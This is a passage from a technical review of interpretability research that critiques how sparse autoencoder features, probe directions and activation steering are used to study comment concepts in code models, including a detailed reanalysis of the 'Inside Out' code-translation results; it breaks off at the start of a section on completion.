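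Nothing in this loss mentions comments, so researchers need labelled examples only after training, to find out what each feature responds to.

An SAE also gives feature activations at every token, whereas the probes in *Inside Out* are applied only to the last token and indicate whether the file had any comments before it. An SAE feature that is active on the words of a comment indicates that the current token belongs to a comment.

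The SAE also has separate directions for detecting a feature and generating it. *Steering LLMs?* describes the encoder as detecting the feature and the decoder as generating it, and takes the decoder's direction as the feature's representation. Imani and colleagues use the CAV for both detection and generation.

### Searching a dictionary for comments

*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes two ways to find a feature. One is to have a language model label each feature based on the texts where it is most active. The other is to start from a concept and compare feature activations on examples with and without it. The pairs of commented and stripped files suit the second approach.

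1. Run both versions of each file through the model and the SAE, and record every feature at every token.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation differs between the two versions.
3. Read the passages where the top features are most active.
4. Test the best candidates on new code, including text that resembles comments but isn't.
5. Change a candidate's activation while the model writes code, and see whether the output changes as expected.

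Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, provide a template for the ranking. They compared buggy Java functions with their corrected versions and scored feature $j$ over $p$ pairs by

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \left| z_j(\mathrm{buggy}_i) - z_j(\mathrm{patched}_i) \right| .$$

Dropping the absolute value would be better for comments. A feature that rises by 1 in half of the pairs and falls by 1 in the other half scores 1 under this formula, even though it has no consistent relation to the change and its signed average is 0. Tahimic and Cheng use a different score for features they want to steer with. They take the share of examples with the property on which the feature is active and subtract the same share for examples without the property. They also discard features active on more than 2 percent of a general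 text sample.

With 16,384 features, some will differ between the versions by chance. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, estimated how large these chance differences get by shuffling their examples between groups 200 times and recording the largest difference for any feature each time. For comments, researchers could repeatedly swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, record the largest difference each time, and keep only features whose real difference exceeds nearly all of those maxima.

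A harder problem is that averaging over all tokens will favour any feature that responds to the English words in the comments. The invented example below shows average activations over a set of Java files. The last column is for files with the comments removed and their text placed in unused strings.

| Feature | Commented | Stripped | Difference | Text in strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
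| B | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Feature A has the largest difference in activation, but it stays active when the words are moved into a string, so it responds to prose in general. Feature B is the best candidate for a comment feature because its activation nearly disappears in the string. Suppose that B is most active on the tokens after `//` and `/*`, and that feature C is active only on `/**`. A researcher who stopped at B would then miss part of what the model represents about Javadoc.

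Such divisions are common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes feature splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. In the example, B might not activate on `/**` because C already accounts for it. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

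Researchers could look for traces that comments leave in later code by comparing only the code tokens that both versions share. This would also be closer to what the probes in *Inside Out* measure.

For the steering step, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that leaves the SAE's errors alone. The rebuilt state $\hat h$ is never quite equal to $h$, so putting it into the model changes the output even if the researcher edits no feature. The alternative is to add only the intended change to the original hidden state:

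$$h' = h + \sum_j (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j .$$

If feature B has an activation of 4 at some token, setting it to 0 subtracts $4 d_B$ and changes nothing else at that layer. Researchers still have to compare the result with edits of the same size in random directions.

### Features with comment labels

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has entries for several features that language models have labelled as comment features. Each entry gives the feature's density, the share of sampled tokens where the feature is active. It also lists the tokens whose scores would rise most if the feature's direction were added just before the model's output.

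| Feature | Label | Density | Promoted tokens include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7, no. 6022 | code comments and documentation | 0.038% | `///`, `//`, `///<`, `/**` |
| Pythia-70M, layer 1, no. 28231 | end comments in code documentation | 0.065% | `/*!`, `//!`, "coffin", "mum" |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, layer 20, no. 91635 | code comments | 0.024% | "Exacts", "makeText", "Unlike" |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 25, no. 4639 (transcoder) | Code and comments | 9.899% | `/**`, `///<`, "Does", "Adds" |

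Feature 6022 is the most convincing. Nine of its ten most promoted tokens are comment markers. The top one is `///`, which opens documentation comments in C# and Rust, and Java's `/**` is ninth. The feature is active on only 0.038 percent of tokens, so even if comments made up just 1 percent of the sampled tokens, it could cover at most 3.8 percent of the comment text. It is therefore unlikely to mean "this token is in a comment". It could be active on the markers themselves, or at the end of a line when another `///` is about to follow. In the second case, it would represent a prediction that a comment is coming rather than the presence of one.

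The Pythia feature in Neuronpedia promotes two documentation markers, `/*!` and `//!`, but its most promoted token is "coffin", and the top ten also include "mum", "liar" and "dad". Its label refers to the ends of comments, although both markers open them. The feature is in an early layer of a very small model, and later layers can transform its effect. The promoted tokens are therefore weak evidence of what the feature does.

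For the feature from Gemma-2-9B-it, Neuronpedia shows two labels written by different language models, "comment syntax in programming code" and "code comments". None of the tokens the feature promotes most is a comment marker. The labels could still be right, because a feature can respond to comments in the input without making the model write one. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that are more sensitive to the input from features that have more effect on the output. Feature 91635 may be more sensitive to the input, while feature 6022 may have more effect on the output.

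The last feature comes from a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict a component's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single hidden state. The feature is active on almost one token in ten in Neuronpedia's sample, about 260 times as often as feature 6022. The sample comes from a broad collection of mostly non-code text, so comments can account for only a small part of this activity. The tokens the feature promotes do fit documentation, since "Does", "Applies" and "Adds" are typical first words of a method's description. The label may describe the feature's strongest activations well but its many weaker ones poorly.

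Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if the only evidence is selected texts where the feature is active. Moderate support requires the label to predict the feature's activity on unseen texts, including some that contain the concept and some that don't. Strong support requires testing the label on difficult counterexamples and comparing the feature with similar ones. For a comment feature, the counterexamples could be the unused strings and commented-out code from the replacement tests. None of the four entries includes such a test.

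Another public entry is easy to mistake for an SAE feature. Stanford NLP's page for concept 215 in its list, "comments and annotations in code snippets", shows the texts with the highest activations. Seven of the top nine are Python programs with a comment or docstring near the start, and the other two are arithmetic problems about bottles. The lower-ranked samples include a definition of successor liability, a legal term, and a question about the toes of polydactyl cats.

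The page for Concept 215 names neither the model nor the method. It belongs to AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark along with large dictionaries for two methods that learn from labelled examples. DiffMean subtracts the average hidden state of texts without a concept from that of texts with it. ReFT-r1 trains one direction for both detection and steering. Concept 215 probably comes from one of these dictionaries. If so, somebody supplied its label in advance, and the page is not evidence that a model's comment direction emerges without supervision.

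### How far to trust a feature

AxBench is also the best-known test of SAEs against simpler methods. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They had a language model write texts with and without each concept, and measured detection by AUC. For steering, another language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

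| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Most of the poor detection seems to come from choosing features by their public labels. When the researchers instead picked the feature that best separated their labelled training texts, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so much of the benchmark can be solved from vocabulary.

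Choosing features with labelled texts improved detection but not steering, where those features scored slightly lower than the original ones. Probe directions detected concepts very well but steered worse than SAE features. This is relevant to *Inside Out* because its CAV is a probe direction. However, AxBench measures whether an answer mentions a concept, and a comment direction might affect a programming task without any visible comment in the output.

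Later work recovered much of the loss in steering by choosing features according to their effect on the output. On Stanford NLP's *AxBench* leaderboard, features filtered with the method from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* average 0.508 across two Gemma-2-9B layers, compared with 0.166 for unfiltered features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen also replaced the labels. They matched features to the tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, discarded features with little effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Their results came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained below those of prompting.

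Comments would be easy to label this way, because a parser can mark every token of a Java file as inside or outside a comment. Researchers could then calculate, for each feature, what share of its active tokens lie in comments and what share of comment tokens activate it. Few concepts can be checked this exactly, and the check would quickly show what feature 6022 responds to.

Even a correct label is weak evidence that a feature will steer a model well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how well a language model could describe their features with how well the features steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model related to those in *Inside Out*, it was 0.46. Keeping only the features that most changed the model's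 next-token probabilities improved steering considerably, but the correlation dropped to about zero.

A feature's effect can also change with the strength of the edit. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B and found that the passages activating it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5 percent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. As they increased the feature's strength, the model began to answer like a contemplative philosopher, and at the highest setting no disclaimers remained. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. A test at one moderate strength would have missed this shift, so researchers studying a comment feature would need to try several strengths and check whether the model writes more comments, different comments or broken code.

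The same researchers found that three features could compensate for one another. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, while suppressing all three reduced the text to bare sentence structures full of placeholders. If a model spreads comment information over separate features for `//`, `/**` and documentation prose, turning one off might not affect a programming task even though the model uses the information.

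Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced basic feature steering with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but found that the results depended on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble telling apart features with similar themes. This would probably be a problem for comments too, since documentation, licence notices and ordinary technical prose have much in common.

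Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt by comparing fully trained SAEs with SAEs trained while some parts stayed at or near random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes with few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge. An SAE can thus pass the usual tests without having learned the model's own features. Finding a "comment feature" in a trained SAE would mean little if a search through a partly random one turned up a feature of similar quality.

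In a second experiment, the researchers built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions. The fourth recovered 43 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An SAE trained mostly on ordinary web text could therefore miss a comment direction that the model has, particularly for rarer forms such as Javadoc.

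### Studies of bugs and correct code

Researchers have applied SAEs to code mainly to detect errors. Melo and colleagues took the features that differed most between buggy and corrected Java functions and gave them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that were buggy) and recall (the share of buggy functions that were flagged). With features from Gemma 2B, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on GitBug-Java, a collection of recent bugs, and did better than three models the researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

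GitBug-Java supplied only 90 bugs, and a fifth of the data served as the test set, so the best result was measured on about 36 functions. On HumanEval, a larger set of artificial bugs, the best F1 was 0.67. A classifier that flagged every function would get the same score, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, because half of the functions are buggy. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, because other researchers had obtained equally interpretable features from models with random weights.

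Tahimic and Cheng looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that track whether code is correct, using 1,000 short Python problems. One feature predicts incorrect programs only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Its reported F1 of 0.821, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, makes it look more useful than it is, because the model solved only 29.9 percent of the problems. Flagging every program as incorrect would give a precision of about 0.70 and an F1 of about 0.82.

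Their steering experiment is the closest published case to steering a comment feature. They added a feature that was more often active before correct solutions than before incorrect ones. Adding it repaired 4.04 percent of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones. If the same 29.9 percent pass rate held for the problems in this test, steering would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points, with 2.8 gained from repairs and 4.4 lost from broken programs. The feature mainly promotes formatting tokens, including spaces, tabs and comments, although some of the repairs changed the algorithm itself.

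The researchers also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write this direction into the residual stream. That broke 83.6 percent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 percent for a control feature. In one example, the altered model produced only comments or empty strings where there had been working code. They conclude that the feature is necessary for generating code.

A more specific possibility is that the chosen features help the model finish a comment and start the program. Every prompt ended with the line `# Solution:`, which is itself a Python comment, and the researchers chose features by their activity at the last token before the answer. Without such a feature, the model might keep writing comments. Repeating the experiment with prompts that end in a function header would test this.

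As of December 2026, no study seems to have steered an SAE feature for comments and then measured performance on a programming task. The evidence on such tasks comes from the probe directions in *Inside Out*.

### What newer Qwen dictionaries make possible

An SAE works only for the model and layer it was trained on, so none of the features above can be transferred to the models in *Inside Out*. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't cover those three models, but it includes SAEs for every layer of seven newer models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The nearest match is Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, like the models Imani and colleagues studied. Its SAEs have about 80,000 features per layer and were trained on the instruction-tuned version.

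With these, researchers could train comment probes on Qwen3.5-27B in the same way as before and then use the SAE to find out what the probes respond to. Let $h^c$ and $h^s$ be the last token's hidden states for the commented and stripped versions of a file, and let $e$ be the part of a hidden state that the SAE fails to rebuild. The difference in the probe's score then splits into one term per feature and a remainder:

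$$w^\top (h^c - h^s) = \sum_j (z^c_j - z^s_j)\, w^\top d_j \;+\; w^\top (e^c - e^s) .$$

If most of the sum came from features for licence notices or English sentences, those features would explain the probe's accuracy. The case for a separate comment concept would be much stronger if most of the sum came from a feature that passes the unused-string test. The remainder could be large, because the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token, and features with information about comments may be too weak to be kept at a closing brace at the end of a long file.

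## Switching a comment concept on or off inside the model

Imani and colleagues also used their probes to activate and deactivate comment concepts while a model worked on a program. They did this rather than tell the model in the prompt to ignore the comments, because models follow such instructions inconsistently.

### The smallest shift that reaches a target

In the probe's formula, a hidden state $e$ has the score $w^\top e + b$, and the CAV is $v = w/|w|$. Adding $\varepsilon v$ to the hidden state raises the score by $\varepsilon\, w^\top v = \varepsilon |w|$, so

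$$P_c(e + \varepsilon v) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^\top e + b + \varepsilon |w|).$$

To bring the probability to a target $P_t$, set the right-hand side equal to $P_t$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. The inverse of the sigmoid is $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(P_t) - b - w^\top e}{|w|} .$$

Imani and colleagues chose 0.01 as the target for deactivation and 0.99 for activation. The logits of these targets are about −4.6 and 4.6.

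Suppose $|w| = 2$ and a commented program has a score of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Deactivation then requires $\varepsilon = (-4.6 - 3)/2 = -3.8$. The first 1.5 units bring the hidden state to the probe's boundary, and the other 2.3 lower the probability to 0.01. A program with a score of 8 would need a shift of −6.3, so the method adjusts the size of the shift for each program.

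No shorter shift reaches the target, because a step of the same length in any other direction changes the score by less. Imani and colleagues describe $\varepsilon$ as the smallest shift that reaches the target "with minimal impact on downstream model loss". But the formula contains only the probe's numbers and the hidden state, so it doesn't measure harm to the model, and even the smallest shift can still be damaging.

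Steering to the target can also overshoot. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain the probe, the stripped file had the hidden state $(1, 1.5)$ and a score of −2, with $|w| = 2.5$. Activating the concept takes a shift of 2.64, which moves the state to about $(2.58, -0.61)$. The commented version of that file was at $(2, 0.5)$, where the probe's reading was 0.82. The probe's reading would be higher for the steered file than for the file that has comments.

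The size of the shift depends partly on scikit-learn's default penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, logistic regression would keep increasing $|w|$ without limit whenever a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, as one almost always can with so many dimensions. The strength of the penalty therefore helps determine $|w|$. If $|w|$ were 4 instead of 2 and the boundary stayed in the same place, the program in the first example would have a score of 6 and need a shift of only −2.65.

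### Working through the layers

Each layer has its own probe and its own CAV. The researchers go through the 64 layers in order:

1. If the probe's test accuracy at this layer is below 0.84, skip the layer.
2. Otherwise, take the hidden state as it is after any shifts at earlier layers, and compute the probe's reading.
3. If the reading is already past the target, leave the hidden state alone. If not, shift it to the target.

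The residual stream carries each shift forward to later layers. If neighbouring layers have similar CAVs, one shift may be enough for several of them. If the CAVs differ, the shifts accumulate. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports that the direction for another concept, the model's confidence that it is on the right track, changed abruptly around layer 13 of Qwen3-8B, and that the directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. Forty perpendicular shifts of 3.8 units would add up to a displacement of 24 units, before counting how the layers in between respond.

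Imani and colleagues chose the accuracy threshold to compare concepts fairly. They were concerned that a fixed threshold such as 0.90 would leave some concepts with many more altered layers than others. Instead, they took the median accuracy over the layers for each concept in each model and used the lowest of these medians, 0.84, as the threshold.

This doesn't equalise the number of layers across concepts. For the concept with the lowest median, about half of the 64 layers reach 84 percent, by definition. For a concept with a higher median, at least half must reach it, and probably many more do. Javadoc in the code model has a median of 96 percent, so the layers that qualify are the upper half plus any with an accuracy between 84 and 96 percent. If 60 layers qualified for Javadoc and 32 for inline comments, switching Javadoc on or off would have nearly twice as many chances to disturb the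 model.

A larger effect for one type of comment could therefore come from a larger intervention. The paper doesn't report how many layers were altered for each concept, so readers can't tell how large the imbalance is. Altering the 32 most accurate layers for every concept would make the number of layers equal, though the shifts at those layers could still differ in size.

### Which tokens change

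Imani and colleagues define a program's embedding as the hidden state of its last token, and their algorithm shifts "the embedding". They do not state whether they shifted the hidden state of only the prompt's last token, of that token and each generated token, or of every token.

If deactivation shifted the hidden state only at the last prompt token, it left the hidden states at the comments' own tokens unchanged. Each new token of the answer can attend to those positions directly, so the model could still use everything in the comments. If deactivation also shifted the hidden state at every new token, it disturbed the model hundreds of times in a long answer.

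Both readings have a further problem. The probes were trained on the last tokens of Java files, which are normally closing braces. A prompt for a chat model usually ends with a marker that opens the answer, and a generated token can be anything from `if` to a semicolon. The probes' scores may be systematically higher or lower on these tokens than on closing braces, in which case the formula would give the wrong shift.

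For some tasks, changing the model's activations at a single token position can be enough. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied models that fill in a missing type annotation, such as `str`, in Python or TypeScript. They changed activations only at the last prompt token because the model predicts the type immediately after it. Translating a program takes many more tokens, so the effect of a change at one position may fade long before the end.

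### Steering without a probe

A simpler source of directions is the difference of means, which Wu and colleagues call DiffMean. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, used it to change which language or library a model chooses. At layer $\ell$ the direction and the intervention are

$$v^{(\ell)} = \mu_+^{(\ell)} - \mu_-^{(\ell)}, \qquad \tilde h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)} ,$$

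where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average hidden states for prompts about the target and prompts about its alternative, $t$ runs over all tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The researchers tried every layer on half of their prompts, kept the one that steered best, and tested it on the other half.

The experiments covered five choices, including Python versus C++ and NumPy versus CuPy, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a smaller relative of the code model in *Inside Out*. Steering substantially changed which option the models chose when the prompt named neither, and often worked even when the prompt asked for the other. Common options such as Python were easier to induce than rare ones such as CuPy. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 4.5 for a choice between two plotting libraries made the target library more frequent, but beyond a moderate strength the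 programs became repetitive or incomplete. A language model judged only whether each program used the target, so the results don't show how many programs worked.

A difference of means and a probe can give very different directions from the same data. Suppose comments raise a hidden state's first dimension by 4 on average, but files vary in that dimension with a standard deviation of 4. Comments raise the second dimension by only 1, but its standard deviation is just 0.5. The second dimension separates files with comments from files without them more clearly, so with normally distributed data a probe's direction would be about $(0.06, 1.00)$. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is $(0.97, 0.24)$. If later layers depend mainly on the first dimension, shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction would hardly affect them, even though the probe's output would change from one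 extreme to the other.

The difference of means also has a natural scale. Setting $\alpha = 1$ moves a hidden state by as much as comments do on average, whereas the probability of 0.99 doesn't correspond to the average effect of comments. In the AxBench tests described earlier, Wu and colleagues also found that differences of means steered better than probe directions. But the difference includes everything that changes on average when comments are removed, including length and English prose. A probe trained on the same pairs has this problem too, but it gives less weight to changes that are small compared with the ordinary variation between files.

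An SAE feature could avoid some of this mixing if tests showed it was specific to comments. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer by scaling a feature's decoder direction to length 1, multiplying it by a chosen coefficient, and adding the result at every token. The direction doesn't depend on a particular set of commented and stripped files. However, this method requires training an SAE for the model first, and other features may compensate for the change.

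| Study | Source of the direction | Layers | Tokens | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imani and colleagues | Probe | All with accuracy of at least 0.84 | Not stated | Enough to reach 0.01 or 0.99 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Difference of means | One, chosen on separate prompts | All | Chosen multiple of the difference |
| Lucchetti and Guha | Difference of means | Five neighbouring layers | Last prompt token | The difference itself |
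| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | SAE features | One | All | Chosen multiple of a unit vector |

### The missing comparison with random directions

Imani and colleagues considered comparing their shifts with shifts in random directions, but judged it unnecessary. They reasoned that two earlier studies had already shown that shifts guided by a probe reliably move a model towards or away from a concept. One of the two is Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*. A workshop version of that work, *Do LLMs Internally “Know” When They Follow Instructions?*, made this comparison and reports higher success at following instructions "compared to random changes".

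Even strong evidence from other concepts would not show why a score on a programming task changes. The formula guarantees that the comment probe reaches its target, so the new reading is not evidence that the model treats the code differently. A change in the task score is evidence of an effect, but that effect may not be specific to the comment concept, because almost any large enough change to a model's internal representation can change its output.

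A random shift can help distinguish between these explanations because it disturbs the model while barely changing the probe's score. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the CAV is typically about $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014. In the first example above, the guided shift lowered the probe's score by 7.6, while a random shift of the same length would typically change it by about 0.1. If both shifts had the same effect on code translation, the comment concept could not explain that effect.

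Lucchetti and Guha's results show how much this comparison can matter. They took prompts on which a model predicted the right type and edited them, without changing what the program did, until the model got the type wrong, so accuracy before steering was zero. The table gives the accuracy after steering for StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model.

| Edit | Language | Steering vector | Random vector |
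|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | Python | 90% | 10% |
| Renamed types | TypeScript | 75% | 11% |
| Renamed variables | Python | 24% | 17% |
| Renamed variables | TypeScript | 29% | 26% |

The vector's direction clearly matters for renamed types, but for renamed variables a random vector repairs nearly as many predictions as the steering vector, so the 24 and 29 percent would be misleading on their own. Lucchetti and Guha mention that noise might trigger backup mechanisms in the model. Another likely reason is that they stopped editing each prompt as soon as the model failed, so many prompts would need only a small change inside the model to restore the right answer. They describe the random vector only as randomly initialised, so its length may have differed from the steering vector's. In the final version, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) extended the experiments to five models and found steering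 more effective than adding worked examples to the prompt.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen set the strength of random directions so that they disturbed the hidden state about as much as suppressing features did. They measured the disturbance by how much longer the hidden state became and by the cosine between its old and new directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, jointly suppressing the three features that had reduced recipes to placeholders made hidden states about 1.5 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64. Fifty random directions gave nearly the same values, 1.58 and 0.64.

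An automatic check found the placeholder pattern in 7 of 72 texts after joint suppression and in 6 of 2,400 after random shifts. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. But random shifts also reduced lexical diversity, the share of distinct words in a text, to 0.65 of its normal value, compared with 0.56 for joint suppression. In Llama-3.1-8B, random shifts left diversity at 0.90 to 0.94 of normal, so the harm from a random shift varies between models and has to be measured in each one.

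In a stricter comparison, the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size and active on ordinary tasks such as recipes. None of the 360 texts had the placeholder pattern, but between 8 and 54 percent of the texts in each set were broken in more ordinary ways, such as repeating a word over and over, compared with 4 percent for the original three features. Suppressing other meaningful directions can therefore do more general damage than suppressing the direction under study. A suitable comparison for comments would suppress probe directions for other properties of Java files, such as the amount of text in strings.

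The length of a shift is informative only relative to the length of the hidden state it changes. In these experiments, the average hidden state has a length of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, at the layer the researchers steered, and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A shift of 10 units is 0.6 percent of the first and 29 percent of the second. Imani and colleagues don't report the lengths of their shifts or of the hidden states, so a reader cannot judge whether their shifts were relatively small.

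### A direction that changes how heavily code is commented

Even a direction that outperforms random ones may work through something other than comments. Jiang and colleagues built their value axis without using any code. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The axis is the difference between the mean hidden state after the player satisfies the rule and the mean just before, measured in the first paragraph after the player has discovered the rule.

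The researchers then steered Qwen3-8B along this axis while it solved 225 LeetCode programming problems, ten times each. They altered layer 21 at both prompt and generated tokens. Steering towards high value produced shorter programs with fewer comments and type hints, while steering towards low value produced longer ones with rambling comments about the model's reasoning.

In one published example, the model has to write a program that decides whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. The low-value program contains a comment of about ten lines. The unsteered program has type hints but no comments, and the high-value program uses the same algorithm without the hints. All three programs incorrectly return `False` for turning "ba" into "ab", even though sorting "ba" gives "ab". Steering changed how much the model explained its solution, but in this case the explanation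 didn't indicate whether the solution worked.

The coding experiment compares different steering strengths along the value axis but doesn't compare the axis with random directions. Steering removed comments in one direction and added them in the other, which is some evidence that the effect isn't just general damage to the model. The results are also consistent with a separate experiment without steering, in which the researchers trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard", which raised the value reading on that word. When asked to use the preferred word in names, these copies wrote fewer comments and type hints, while unrelated words had little effect. Copies trained to avoid a word showed the reverse.

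Comments in the output can therefore increase or decrease because the model's confidence has changed. The reverse is possible too. If the CAV in *Inside Out* overlaps with a similar confidence direction, activating "comments" could make the model more or less hesitant, and its programs could change for that reason. Researchers could test this by building a value axis for the same models, scaling it to a unit vector $u$, and removing it from the CAV:

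$$v' = v - (v^\top u)\,u .$$

If steering along $v'$ had the same effect as steering along $v$, confidence along that axis would not be the explanation.

### Checks for a steering experiment

A convincing test of the comment concept would need at least these checks:

- State which tokens and layers change, and give the size of each shift as a share of the hidden state's length.
- Use the same number of layers and the same relative shifts for every type of comment.
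- Record the shifts in the guided run, repeat the run with many random directions of the same lengths, and confirm at a late layer that the total disturbance matches.
- Repeat it with directions for other properties, including text length, English prose and confidence.
- Try several strengths in both directions, and look at whether the programs still compile and what kinds of errors they contain.
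- Compare steered comment-free code with the same code when it has real comments, to see whether the model's answers become more alike.

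## Effects on code translation, completion and refinement

Imani and colleagues steered their models on three tasks: translating Java programs into other languages, completing a statement in a larger project, and revising code after a reviewer's comment. They report that switching comment concepts on or off changed performance by −90 to +67 percent. Each figure comes from fewer than 20 examples, and the −90 percent probably reflects extra text around the code rather than worse code.

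### Four runs for each task

The researchers ran each model on code with comments, once normally and once with a comment concept deactivated. They then removed the comments and ran the model twice more, once normally and once with the concept activated.

Deactivation leaves the comments in the prompt, so if the score still falls, the model may have been relying on the internal signal and not only on the words. Activation supplies the signal without the words. If only the signal matters, activation should restore any performance lost when the comments were removed.

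In the tables below, "off" means deactivation and "on" means activation. Each cell gives the score before and after steering. For translation and completion, the scores are counts calculated from the published percentages.

In the published results, the activation tests for all four concepts start from the same score. The researchers describe removing only the comment type under study, but the shared score suggests that they removed every comment and then activated each concept on the whole sample, including programs that never had a comment of that type. The effects of deleting comments and deactivating the concept can therefore be compared only for comments in general.

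### Translation

The translation programs come from *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the bugs that language models introduce when they translate code. Its Java portion includes 200 small programs from a collection called CodeNet, each with one test made up of an input and the expected output. A translation succeeds if it compiles, runs without crashing and produces that output.

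One test per program is a lenient check, since some translations that pass it would presumably fail others. Pan and colleagues found that, across their datasets, translations failed more often where programs had more tests, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.85 depending on the model.

Imani and colleagues found comments in 47 of the 200 programs and sampled 43 of them. The paper gives the results for translation into Python, and a supplement covers C, C++ and Go. The table shows how many programs each model translated correctly. All "on" columns are out of 43.

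| Concept | Code, off | General, off | Reasoning, off | Code, on | General, on | Reasoning, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any comment (43) | 22 → 23 | 17 → 21 | 33 → 37 | 20 → 26 | 18 → 22 | 36 → 30 |
| Javadoc (12) | 8 → 7 | 3 → 5 | 8 → 11 | 20 → 22 | 18 → 19 | 36 → 38 |
| Inline (16) | 9 → 11 | 8 → 9 | 14 → 15 | 20 → 22 | 18 → 21 | 36 → 35 |
| Multiline (15) | 5 → 6 | 6 → 8 | 11 → 11 | 20 → 22 | 18 → 19 | 36 → 30 |

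The paper lists 15 programs with inline comments and 16 with multiline comments, but its percentages are possible only if those counts are swapped. For example, a success rate of 56.25 percent is possible with 16 programs (9 successes) but not with 15.

Each program seems to belong to just one comment type, since the programs in the three types add up to 43 and the correct translations before deactivation add up to each model's total in the top row. For the code model, 8, 9 and 5 make 22. This allows a comparison that Imani and colleagues don't make. Deactivating each program's own comment type gives 24, 22 and 37 correct translations in the code, general and reasoning models, while deactivating the general comment concept gives 23, 21 and 37. If the types were separate concepts with separate effects on translation, these totals could easily have differed by more.

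Imani and colleagues conclude that deactivation generally improves translation, and the counts rise in 10 of the 12 cases. But the cases aren't independent, because the lower three rows cover the same programs as the top row. For comments in general, the count rises by one program in the code model and by four in each of the other models.

The activation results make these gains harder to interpret. If an internal comment signal interfered with translation, deactivating it should improve translation and activating it should make translation worse. But in the code and general models, all four activations also improved translation. Only the reasoning model fits the expected pattern for comments in general. It translated 33 programs correctly with comments, 36 without them, 37 with the concept deactivated, and 30 with the concept activated in stripped code. In the same model, however, activating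 the Javadoc concept raised the count from 36 to 38.

Success rates also don't show how the remaining translations failed. Pan and colleagues sorted failures into programs that didn't compile, crashed, gave the wrong output or never stopped. Sorting failed steered translations the same way would show whether steering affects a program's logic or only whether it is valid Python.

### Completion

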